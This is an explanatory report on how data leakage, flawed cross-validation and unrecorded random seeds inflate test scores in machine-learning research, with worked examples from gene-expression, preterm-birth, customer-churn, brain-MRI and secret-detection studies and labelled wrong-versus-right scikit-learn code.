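# Data leakage, incorrect cross-validation and missing random seeds in machine-learning research code

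## What does a test score claim, and what can make it wrong?

Supervised machine learning methods learn a prediction rule from examples. Each example, or row, pairs measurements, called features, with a known outcome, called the label. For instance, a row might pair a patient's age, weight and blood tests with whether that patient later developed high blood pressure. An algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features, and the resulting rule is the model. Researchers then check the model's predictions on rows it did not learn from, and the result is the test score.

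In many sciences, researchers now use a model's test score as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) call this "ML-based science" in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The claim may be that brain scans carry traces of a disease, or that complex models forecast civil wars better than older statistical methods do. If the score is wrong, the claim loses its support, however careful the rest of the study was. Most of the errors described in this report are mistakes in a few lines of code, and following a study from start to finish helps show where they enter.

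### The steps of a study

Suppose a team has the records of 1,000 patients and wants to predict who will develop high blood pressure within a year. The team first decides which outcome to predict, which features to use, and which future patients the model is for. It then collects the rows and labels, and sets aside some rows that the model will not learn from.

Next the team prepares the data. It may fill gaps, put features on a common scale, drop features that look useless, or add copies of rows from the rarer class (oversampling). Some steps treat each row separately, such as converting pounds to kilograms, and carry no information from one patient to another. Others draw on many rows at once, such as subtracting the average weight. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "preprocessing" for this second kind. An average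 over all 1,000 patients carries a little information about the patients the team meant to keep aside.

The team then fits several models, chooses one, tests it and reports the score. For this it needs three sets of rows:

- The **training set** is the data the algorithm uses to fit each model.
- The **validation set** is the data the team uses to choose between models. The choice includes hyperparameters, which are settings that the algorithm does not learn for itself, such as the depth of a decision tree.
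- The **test set** is the data the team uses once, at the end, to measure the chosen model.

Labels in published papers are an unreliable guide to these roles. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) point out in *Don't Push the Button!* that papers often call the test set a "validation set". A row's role depends on how the team used it. If the team used some rows to decide when to stop training a neural network, those rows belong to development whatever the paper calls them, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) insist in their tutorial *Model validation in machine learning*.

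With little data, setting aside a single test set is wasteful, so many teams use cross-validation instead. In five-fold cross-validation, the team divides its 1,000 patients into five folds of 200, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every fold. The reported score is the average of the five results. That score is likely to be too high if the team also uses it to pick the best of 20 hyperparameter settings, because the test folds have then helped to choose the model. Nested cross-validation avoids this by picking the setting with an inner cross-validation run only on the training folds, then retraining with that setting and testing on the outer fold. It takes more computing. Trying 20 settings takes 100 model fits in plain five-fold cross-validation, and 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 with five inner and five outer folds.

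Accuracy, the share of test rows that the model labels correctly, is easy to misread when one class is rare. If 50 of the 1,000 patients develop high blood pressure, a model that always predicts "no" has 95% accuracy but identifies none of them. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Two positive and five negative patients make ten positive-negative pairs, and a model that orders eight of them correctly has an AUC of 0.8. A perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing or predicting "no" for everyone gives 0.5.

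### What the score estimates

The test rows are only a stand-in. What the team wants to know is how the model would do on new patients, and statisticians write that quantity as an expected loss:

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Here f is the model, X and Y are the features and outcome of a new case drawn from the population the claim is about, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, R is the error rate and 1 − R is the accuracy. Nobody has the whole population, so the team averages L over its test rows. That average is a fair estimate of R provided that the test rows resemble draws from the population and had no influence on f.

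The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the team has to decide what will be new when someone uses the model. Baygin and colleagues consider 600 short segments of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from 30 people. If the model will monitor those same 30 people, unseen segments of their recordings are a reasonable test. If it is supposed to diagnose strangers, each new case is a person, so the study has only 30 independent cases. Shuffling the segments and repeating the cross-validation a hundred times would give a very steady score, but it would not measure how well the model diagnoses strangers.

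Some tasks involve no new cases. Apicella and colleagues give the example of someone who only needs to classify the documents in one database. The method may then legitimately train on all the documents, without their labels. The same code would be wrong in a study of how well a method classifies documents from elsewhere.

Even a valid score is uncertain, especially when the test set is small. In a teaching example by Baygin and colleagues, a 15% test set contains 18 records, of which about three are positive on average. One lucky split puts only one positive record in the test set and gives 17 correct answers out of 18, or 94.4%, while another split of the same data gives 77.8%.

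Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of the models that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same population, rather than the error of the particular model the team has fitted. A researcher comparing methods wants that average, but a hospital about to install one model would rather know the error of that model. The usual error bars are also too narrow, because each row is used for both training and testing, which makes the fold scores correlated. In a simulation with 90 rows and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. This imprecision is present even in a correct analysis, and the errors below add to it.

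### Data leakage

Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) gave an early formal treatment of the main error, data leakage, in *Leakage in data mining*. They had encountered it in industry projects and in disputes over public prediction contests, and they defined it as bringing in information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". They argued that existing accounts could not handle data whose rows depend on one another, and proposed stating the modeling goal explicitly and then enforcing a "learn-predict separation" between what the model learns from and what it has to predict.

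Data leakage occurs when a model is built using information it would not have in its claimed use, which makes its score misleading. Whether a variable causes leakage depends on that use, so nobody can draw up a fixed list of forbidden variables. For example, a record of blood-pressure medication may be a good input for predicting strokes, but it reveals the answer when the task is to predict high blood pressure.

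*Common pitfalls*, a chapter in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates the effect with 200 rows of 10,000 random features and randomly assigned labels. No model can be expected to beat 50% accuracy on these data. If the code uses all the rows to select the 25 features most strongly associated with the labels, and only then splits the data into training and test sets, the test accuracy is 76%. If it splits the data first and selects features using only the training set, the accuracy is 50%.

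A method's clean score is the score it gets without the error, and inflation is the reported score minus the clean score. Inflation is usually positive but can be negative, and Sasse and colleagues count errors in both directions as leakage. Steps that don't use the labels, such as rescaling, can bias cross-validation up or down depending on the data and the model, according to work by Moscovich and Rosset cited in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026).

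Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between features and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The reporting standards in *REFORMS* (2023) contain nearly the same definition. Kapoor and Narayanan used a survey that found leakage in 17 fields to classify it into eight types in three families. The hypertension, tissue-image and autism examples below come from published studies that they discuss.

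| Family | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separate | No test set | A team scores its model on the rows that trained it. |
| | Joint preprocessing | A program oversamples the rare class before the split, so copies of one row land on both sides. |
| | Joint feature selection | A team picks the genes that best track a disease in all patients, test patients included. |
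| | Duplicates | A dataset holds the same scan twice, once in training and once in test. |
| Illegitimate features | Illegitimate features | A model predicts hypertension from the use of antihypertensive drugs. |
| Test set does not match the claim | Temporal leakage | A forecasting model trains on data from after its test period. |
| | Dependent samples (group leakage) | Tissue images of one patient sit in both sets, while the claim concerns new patients. |
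| | Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest. |

It is debatable whether sampling bias belongs in this classification. Leaving out borderline cases makes the test easier without clearly giving the model any information it shouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it has the same cause, a spurious correlation between features and outcome, and the same effect, an overestimate of performance. They distinguish it from ordinary failure to generalize, where a result holds for the population in the claim but someone applies it to a different one.

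Test-set selection means choosing a model, setting, stopping point or seed by its score on the data used for the final report. It has no row of its own and belongs with the first family, since the test data shape the model through the researcher's decisions. Sasse and colleagues count as training data any data the researchers used to make a choice, as well as the data the algorithm used to fit its parameters.

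Most of these mistakes are easy to make because, in most scientific studies, the researcher has the complete dataset from the first day, and only the order of the code keeps the test rows out of the model. In a prediction contest, an outside party prepares the dataset and withholds the test labels until the end.

### Random seeds

A missing random seed is a different kind of fault. Machine-learning code makes random choices when it shuffles rows before splitting them, generates synthetic rows, sets the starting weights of a neural network, and picks the features that each tree in a random forest may use. These choices depend on a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns one starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. The same program with the same seed makes the same choices.

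By default, scikit-learn sets no seed, so results change from run to run. In a user guide example, a program fits one classifier twice to the same data without resetting its random generator in between. The weight on the first feature is 8.85 after the first fit and 6.71 after the second. With a fixed integer as the seed, the two models would be identical.

Failing to record the random seed does not bias the score. Suppose a method's accuracy averages 80% over all possible seeds and single runs fall between 77% and 83%. A run without a recorded seed is one draw from that range, and many such runs would average 80%. But a reader who sees one number learns nothing about the range, and nobody can rerun the program and get exactly the published figure. Recording the seed fixes only the second problem. Trying ten seeds and publishing the best score does bias the result, even if every seed is recorded,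 because it is a form of test-set selection.

### Two senses of "reproducible"

The leaky demonstration with random labels has all its seeds fixed, so anyone who runs the code in the same software environment should get the same wrong score of 76%. The literature uses "reproducible" both for getting the same number again and for getting the right number.

The terms were used inconsistently even before machine learning adopted them. Barba (2018) found that some fields use "reproduce" to mean getting the same results from the same data and methods, while others use "replicate" for the same thing. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that has run large projects to recheck published findings, admitted in December 2025 that its usage had been inconsistent. It now defines reproducibility as investigating the same question with the same data and analysis, and uses "replicability" for tests on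 independent data. By this narrow definition, the leaky demonstration is fully reproducible.

Kapoor and Narayanan use a broader definition, under which a finding is reproducible if its code and data are available and the analysis of the data is correct. They call the narrow property computational reproducibility and argue that it is too weak a standard, since a result that comes from an outright bug would meet it. They therefore count errors that change or challenge a paper's findings as irreproducibility. The drawback is that "irreproducible" can mean either that the code would not run or that it ran and was wrong, and the reader has to find out which.

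Reproducibility in the narrow sense is still worth having. Without the code and data, nobody outside the team can check a claim that the test rows stayed apart, and a program that runs immediately leaves more time for finding its mistakes. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a failure in the broad sense means that the evidence has fallen short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds in narrower circumstances than originally asserted. It does not prove that the claim is false. Kapoor and Narayanan do not treat such failures as a sign of carelessness. Narayanan has had several in his own applied work and expects to have more.

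## How does preparing the data before splitting it leak the test set?

Most analysis scripts load the whole dataset into one table and clean it before dividing it into training and test sets. This order is convenient, and it is harmless for many cleaning steps. It causes leakage when a step combines information from all the rows and the model then uses the result.

In scikit-learn, calling `fit` on a scaler computes the mean and spread of each column, and calling `transform` subtracts that mean and divides by that spread. The test rows have to go through `transform`, because the model was trained on scaled inputs, but including them in `fit` leaks the test set.

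### What each step learns

| Step | What `fit` learns | How test rows get in | Uses labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The mean and spread of each column | They shift the mean and spread | No |
| Filling gaps | A median, or a formula that predicts the missing value from other columns | Their values shape the median or formula | Only if the outcome is among those columns |
| Principal components | The few directions along which rows vary most, which then replace the original columns | They tilt the directions toward themselves | No |
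| Category encoding | The list of categories, sometimes with their frequencies | They add categories and change frequencies | No |
| Target encoding | The average outcome in each category | Their outcomes go into the averages | Yes |
| Feature selection | Which columns to keep | Their outcomes help to decide | Usually |
| Oversampling | Where the rare-class rows lie | The training set receives copies or blends of them | Yes, to find the rare class |

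Steps that ignore the labels usually do little damage when there are many rows. Suppose the weights of the 1,000 patients in the running example have a standard deviation of 15 kg. The mean of all 1,000 typically differs from the mean of the 800 training patients by about a quarter of a kilogram, so using the mean of all 1,000 shifts every patient's scaled weight by the same small amount. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured the effect on a public dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, some of whom had canceled their contracts. Fitting the scaler before the split left the average accuracy at 76.7% and changed the AUC from 0.8047 to 0.8045.

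*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, allows researchers to screen columns on all the data before cross-validation if the screening ignores the outcome. They may, for example, keep the 1,000 columns with the highest variance, because such a filter cannot favor columns that happen to track the outcome. Moscovich and Rosset's work on rescaling suggests that this exemption is only approximately right, and the bias can be larger when there are far more columns than rows. If principal components are computed on all the data, with 50 rows and 5,000 columns, a single unusual test row can pull a component toward itself. The model then gets a better description of that row than it would get of a new patient's row.

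Some preparation steps use the labels in ways that are easy to miss. Filling gaps using every column, including the outcome, puts information about the outcome into the inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan found that filling gaps in the training and test data together had distorted published comparisons of civil-war forecasts. In a prominent cancer-microbiome study, the normalization step left traces of the cancer type in the data. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that computes hundreds of numerical features from medical scans. It lists harmonization, which corrects for differences between scanners, among the steps that inflate scores when researchers fit them before the split.

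Target encoding is the clearest example of leakage through labels. It replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the patients in it. If the averages are computed before splitting, they include the test patients' outcomes. Each patient's outcome makes up a fiftieth of the average in a postcode with 50 patients, but all of it in a postcode with one, so a test patient who lives alone in a postcode has their label among the inputs. Rare categories also cause trouble within the training set, because the model learns to rely on an encoding that contains each row's own label. The usual remedy is to encode each training row using only the outcomes of other training rows.

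### Keeping every step inside the fold

A small difference in code can make an analysis wrong. Here a program keeps the 100 columns most strongly associated with the labels and then cross-validates a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each test row the label of the most similar training row.

```python
# Wrong: the selector learns from every row, test rows included
selector = SelectKBest(f_classif, k=100)
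X_small = selector.fit_transform(X, y)
scores = cross_val_score(KNeighborsClassifier(n_neighbors=1),
                         X_small, y, cv=5)
```

The cross-validation in the last statement is correct in itself, but the columns it works with already reflect the labels of all five folds. The repair is to hand the selector and the classifier to the cross-validation as one object:

```python
# Right: each fold gets its own selector, fitted on its training rows
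model = make_pipeline(
    SelectKBest(f_classif, k=100),
    KNeighborsClassifier(n_neighbors=1),
)
scores = cross_val_score(model, X, y, cv=5)
```

A pipeline is a list of steps that behaves like a single model. For each fold, `cross_val_score` makes an unfitted copy of the pipeline and calls `fit` on the training rows, which selects the columns and trains the classifier on them. It then calls `predict` on the test rows, which uses the columns already selected. Scalers, imputers and encoders can go into the same list.

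With five folds, the program selects columns five times, and the five lists often differ. These differences don't invalidate the cross-validated score, because it measures the performance of the whole pipeline, including column selection. Researchers who want to publish one list can get it by running the pipeline once more on all the data.

A pipeline prevents leakage only from the steps it contains. If a colleague compared all the patients a year earlier, including those now in the test set, and deleted the genes that looked uninteresting from a spreadsheet, the score will be wrong even if the code has no errors.

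### A near-perfect score from noise

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook has a well-known example of how wrong the resulting error estimate can be. It uses 50 rows in two equal classes and 5,000 columns of random numbers unrelated to the classes, so the true error rate is 50%. The example follows the wrong procedure above, using all 50 rows to pick the 100 columns most correlated with the labels and then cross-validating a nearest-neighbor classifier on those columns. The cross-validated error averages 3%.

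With enough random columns, some will correlate strongly with the labels by chance. Over 50 rows, the correlation between a random column and the labels is typically about 0.14 above or below zero. Among 5,000 such columns, the largest correlation will be around 0.5 in absolute value, and the top 100 will all exceed about 0.33. These correlations are calculated from all 50 rows, including those that cross-validation holds out, so the pattern that the classifier learns on the training folds also holds in the test fold.

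A rough calculation shows how weak accidents add up to a strong score. Suppose a classifier averages the k selected columns, after flipping the sign of those that run the other way. If each has a correlation of about r with the labels, averaging keeps the signal and shrinks the noise by a factor of √k. The share of rows it gets right is then approximately

accuracy ≈ Φ( r√k / √(1 − r²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The table applies the formula to random data, where the honest accuracy is 50%.

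| Rows | Random columns | Columns kept | Average correlation of kept columns | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.37 | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.19 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 65% |

More rows help only slowly, because chance correlations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows. Even with 5,000 rows, 100 hand-picked columns of noise look somewhat predictive.

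Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of course notes, uses the dimensions in the second row of the table and also gives an error of 3%. The approximation suggests an error nearer 20%, so the 3% may have been carried over from the textbook's more extreme case. Either figure is well below the error of about 50% that the notes give when the selection is moved inside the folds.

### Gene-expression studies, 2002 and 2025

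Proportions like the textbook's were common in early cancer genomics. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and a typical study had between 10 and 100 samples. Several groups had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tissue almost without error. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) reanalyzed two of the public datasets behind these reports. One had 62 colon samples (40 tumor and 22 normal) and 2,000 genes. The other had 72 samples of two kinds of leukemia and 7,129 genes.

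Ambroise and McLachlan first repeated the kind of analysis that had been published. They added genes one at a time to a simple linear classifier, choosing each by its leave-one-out error (cross-validation with a single sample in each test fold). Since every sample was used to choose the genes, the same cross-validation could not also measure the result fairly. It gave an error of 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukemia data, each with only three genes. When they repeated the gene selection inside each fold of a ten-fold cross-validation, the errors were about 15% and 5%.

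A second method gave similar results. They trained a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between two classes) on all the genes, discarded the genes with the least weight, and repeated this with the remaining genes. They split the colon samples into two halves 50 times, each time selecting genes using only one half and testing on the other. The lowest average test error was 17.5%, with 26 genes.

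The correction weakened the finding, but the genes still clearly did better than calling every colon sample a tumor, which would be wrong 35% of the time. The corrected results no longer suggested that three genes could give a near-perfect test.

Ambroise and McLachlan then shuffled the colon labels at random 20 times, which removed any real link between genes and disease. The leave-one-out error was still close to zero with 128 selected genes and around 10% with eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% error rate expected from guessing in proportion to the class sizes of 40 and 22.

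However, six of the colon samples had doubtful labels, and the bias almost vanished without them. Ambroise and McLachlan gave this little weight, because deleting the samples that are hard to classify will bring the error near zero whichever genes the rule uses.

Their remedy was published in 2002, but the error is still easy to make. Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025) describe making it themselves in *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*. They were checking a 2016 study by Heng and colleagues, in which eight genes in mothers' blood seemed to predict early birth. The data came from blood samples taken at two points in pregnancy from 165 women in Calgary, 51 of whom delivered early.

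Gene studies often begin with a differential expression analysis, which lists the genes whose activity differs between two groups. It feels like exploration rather than modeling, and Hornaday and colleagues ran it on all the women before splitting them. Their neural network then reached a test AUC of 0.85. A journal rejected the paper, and one of the reviewers pointed out the leak. When the team redid the analysis inside each training fold, the neural network's AUC fell to about 0.55, and that of logistic regression, a much simpler method, fell from 0.65 to 0.54. The team also reassessed the 2016 model and concluded that it may have had the same flaw.

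Researchers often compare training and test scores, because a large gap usually means that a model has memorized its training data. The leaky neural network would have passed this check, since its training AUC of 0.79 was lower than its test score. Leakage had hidden the gap by raising the test score. The corrected network had an AUC of 0.87 in training and 0.55 in testing, which makes the memorization clear.

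Hornaday and colleagues also tested their corrected models on 98 women from Detroit and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52. The Detroit women were younger, mostly African American and at higher risk, so a drop there could have had other causes, but the corrected Calgary score was already close to chance. The choice of genes was also unstable, since the stepwise method picked none of its top genes more than twice in ten rounds of selection.

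### How oversampling carries rows across the split

Feature selection passes on a summary of the test labels. Oversampling can pass on the test rows themselves.

The simplest kind of oversampling copies rare-class rows until the classes are equal in size. In a dataset of 300 pregnancies, of which 38 ended early and 262 at term, this adds 224 early-birth rows, so each original appears about seven times. If the program then runs ten-fold cross-validation, the chance that a given early-birth row and its six copies all land in the same fold is about one in a million. The classifier has therefore almost always trained on an exact copy of any early-birth row it is tested on.

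SMOTE, the synthetic method, makes new rows instead of copies. It takes a rare-class row, picks one of that row's nearest neighbors in the same class, and places a new row at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ between 0 and 1

If synthetic rows are created before the split, one in the training set may have a parent in the test set. Synthetic rows also end up in the test set while their parents are in the training set. With an 80/20 split, each parent has a 20% chance of landing in the test set, so about 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the synthetic training rows should have at least one of their two parents there. Roy found 36.6% in the telephone data.

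Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on pure noise in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*. They generated 10,000 rows with five random features and labelled a random 10% as positive. A classifier had an AUC of 0.49 without oversampling, 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before it.

Unlike the textbook's noise example, this case has 2,000 rows for every feature, so a shortage of data isn't the cause. Balancing the classes adds about 8,000 synthetic positives to about 1,000 real ones, and the synthetic rows lie on short lines between the real ones. A flexible classifier can learn where those lines run and then recognize the test points that lie on them.

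Splitting first and oversampling only the training rows prevents this leak. Scikit-learn's pipeline doesn't support steps that add rows, but the companion library imbalanced-learn provides one that does. That pipeline runs the oversampler during `fit` and skips it during `predict`, so the test set contains only real rows and keeps its original class balance.

```python
from imblearn.pipeline import make_pipeline

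model = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), SMOTE(random_state=0),
                      RandomForestClassifier(random_state=0))
scores = cross_val_score(model, X, y, cv=5, scoring="roc_auc")
```

### The preterm-birth recordings

A public database released in 2008 holds an electrohysterogram from each of 300 real pregnancies. An electrohysterogram records the electrical activity of the uterus through electrodes on the abdomen. Doctors would like to use these recordings to predict whether a woman will deliver early, and a string of papers reported that machine learning could do this with near-perfect accuracy.

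Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies with clear prediction results on this database and judged only three of them sound. Eight tested their models on a subset of the records without justifying the choice, which makes results erratic and avoids class imbalance. Two cut the recordings into segments, which risks putting pieces of one woman's recording on both sides of the split. The other eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting. The three sound studies had modest results. One reached 89% accuracy on a set of records where always predicting a term birth would score 86%.

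Since the papers did not settle the order of the steps, Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all eleven methods. They reimplemented more than 50 features, filled in missing details as favorably as they could, and ran each method with the oversampling before the split and again with it after. Six of the studies had reported an AUC for the full set of recordings:

| Classifier and oversampling method | Reported AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
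|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

ADASYN is a relative of SMOTE that makes more synthetic rows where the rare class is hard to learn. Without leakage, all eleven methods had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.62. Oversampling done properly raised the same classifier's AUC by 0.02 to 0.11, far less than the 0.4 or 0.5 that the published scores would require.

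Vandewiele and colleagues' rebuilt versions of the studies came close to the published scores when they oversampled too early and fell far short when they did not. This is strong but indirect evidence about the cause, because it does not show that each team's code made this mistake. They acknowledged that their versions might differ slightly from the originals, but thought it very unlikely that small differences could account for near-perfect scores. One of their reviewers called the errors quite obvious. They agreed, and replied that this was the reason to publish, since so many studies had passed peer review with them.

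*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes a later method that can check the same papers without rebuilding anything. It tests whether the published scores are arithmetically possible for the experiment that a paper describes. With 38 early births, for example, a model can detect 37 of them (97.4%) or all 38 (100%), but not 99%. Averaging over folds makes more values possible, especially if the folds hold unequal numbers of early births, so the test has to consider every way of distributing the records among the folds before it can rule out a score. If no distribution can produce a score, the test data were not what the paper says they were. Synthetic rows in the test folds would cause such a mismatch.

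### Separating the order from the oversampling

The preterm studies used oversampling and apparently used it too early. Roy's audit of the telephone data varied these two choices separately. The dataset comes from IBM and describes the customers of a fictional company, 1,869 of whom had left. Roy trained ten kinds of classifier with 15 random seeds each and handled the imbalance with either SMOTE or class weighting, which adds no rows and makes the training algorithm count a mistake on a rare-class row more heavily.

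Roy's main measure was the F1 score for customers who left. It combines precision (the share of predicted leavers who did leave) with recall (the share of leavers that the model found) by taking their harmonic mean, and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over all classifiers and seeds:

| Order of steps | SMOTE | Class weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before the split | 0.839 | 0.572 |
| Preparation after the split | 0.579 | 0.570 |

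Only the combination of SMOTE and early preparation inflates the score. The paper's headline figure of 13.1 points is an average of the SMOTE runs, which were inflated by 26 points, and the class-weighting runs, which were not inflated. With SMOTE, the inflation ranged from 15 points for logistic regression to 30 for a neural network, which fits the idea that flexible models are better at memorizing. Roy found the same contrast between SMOTE and class weighting in data from an Iranian telephone company and from a bank.

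The class-weighting result makes sense because class weighting creates no synthetic rows. Scaling is then the only step done before the split, and it leaks almost nothing in a dataset of this size. The comparison shows that preparing data in the wrong order does not always ruin a result.

Roy attributes the inflation to interpolation across the split, but part of it probably comes from the changed class balance. Oversampling before the split also raises the share of leavers in the test set from 27% to 50%, and F1 for a class rises as that class becomes more common. A classifier with the same true and false positive rates as Roy's clean SMOTE runs would go from an F1 of about 0.58 to about 0.68 on the balanced test set without any leak. By that estimate, about 10 of the 26 points come from the class balance and the rest from the leak. AUC, which does not depend on class balance, also rose,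 by 5.4 points averaged over SMOTE and class weighting.

Even the leaky SMOTE runs reached only 84% accuracy, while published accuracies for this dataset range from 95% to 99%. Roy did not rerun the most cited of these studies, which reports 99.01%, and does not claim that leakage explains its result. That study used SMOTE-ENN, a variant that adds synthetic rows and then deletes rows whose nearest neighbors mostly have a different label. Doing this before the split would remove many of the customers that are hardest to classify from the test set, much as dropping the doubtful samples did for the colon data. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because papers on this dataset rarely describe the order of their steps in enough detail.

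## How can a split put the same patient, place or period on both sides?

Wrapping every preparation step in a pipeline does not fix a bad split. Most programs assign rows to the training and test sets at random, as scikit-learn's `train_test_split` does by default. This works when each row is an independent draw from the population, but fails when rows are related, such as scans of one patient, copies of one file, or readings from neighboring days or fields.

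Suppose a hospital has ten scans from each of 1,000 patients, and a program randomly puts 20% of the scans in the test set. A test scan comes from a patient who isn't in the training set only if that patient's other nine scans are also in the test set. The chance of that is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million, so the 2,000 test scans will almost certainly include none from a new patient. On average, a test scan has about seven others from the same patient in the training set. Even with two scans per patient, about four in five test scans would come from a patient the model had trained on.

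Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, imagine two healthy people who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second and two people with Parkinson's disease who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this example, and they put a model's accuracy on an unseen person at roughly 50%. But if the study has ten records from each person and shuffles them into training and test sets, the model scores 100% by recognizing the four people from their speeds, learning for instance that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill.

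### Duplicates

Exact copies are the simplest case. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) examined SecretBench, a collection of passwords, keys and other secrets that programmers left in code on GitHub. It compared the 200 characters on either side of each possible secret, because detection models use the surrounding code. Of the 97,479 samples, 69.3% had surroundings identical to those of at least one other sample. Another 8.7% were near duplicates, with almost the same names and values, and the remaining 22% were unique.

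To save computing, the experiments used only 23,352 samples from seven programming languages. Of these, 13,779 were exact duplicates of only 653 distinct texts, an average of 21 copies each. In a shuffled five-fold cross-validation, about 58% of the test samples would therefore have an exact copy in the training folds. The table gives each model's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predicted and true labels. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses.

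| Model | All samples, shuffled | One copy of each exact duplicate | Tested on unique samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, only the last layers trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The random forest's performance fell the most: it missed 14% of the secrets in the first test and 44% in the last. The performance of GraphCodeBERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of code, fell much less. The last column may not measure leakage alone, because the training data also changed and unique samples may be harder for other reasons.

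The remedy is to delete the copies before splitting, or to give every copy of a text the same group number and keep each group on one side. Near duplicates also require a similarity threshold. Soltaniani and Ghafari counted two samples as near duplicates if they shared at least 80% of their distinct names and values, and at least 70% when counting repeats.

### Several records from one person

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured group leakage directly. An MRI scan of the head is a stack of flat images, called slices, and many studies train a neural network to classify slices one at a time. Yagis and colleagues took scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people from a public collection called OASIS, and kept the eight most detailed slices of each brain. They trained the same networks with nested cross-validation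 in two ways, dealing out either slices or whole people to the folds. They repeated this on other datasets, including one in which they gave each person in OASIS a random label. These are the test accuracies of one of their three networks:

| Dataset | People | Split by slice | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 94.2% | 66.0% |
| Alzheimer's, random subsets of OASIS | 34 | 99.2% | 54.4% |
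| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 95.9% | 53.4% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 95.3% | 70.1% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 94.0% | 48.2% |
| Parkinson's, one Italian hospital | 34 | 96.0% | 53.9% |

The results with random labels leave little doubt that the network was recognizing individual brains. Nothing in the images could predict the labels, but all eight slices of a brain had the same label, so a network that recognized a brain from training could label its test slices correctly. Leakage also made small datasets look better than large ones. When Yagis and colleagues cut OASIS from 200 people to 34, the score without leakage fell by 12 points and the score with leakage rose by five.

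The 28-point gap on OASIS may overstate how much leakage would inflate a well-tuned network's accuracy. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted badly when they split the data by person, with 96% accuracy in training and 66% in testing. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues that split by person and reached 79% on 666 people. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) found accuracies between 66% and 90% in studies that confirmed they had split by person.

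Group leakage may explain only part of a suspicious result. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a failed attempt to replicate accuracies above 99.9% on functional MRI. Splitting by slice gave scores much closer to the original than splitting by person did, but the median was still only 84%.

In code, the repair takes one extra column, which identifies the person behind each row:

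```python
# All scans of a patient go to the same fold
scores = cross_val_score(model, X, y, groups=patient_id,
                         cv=GroupKFold(n_splits=5))
```

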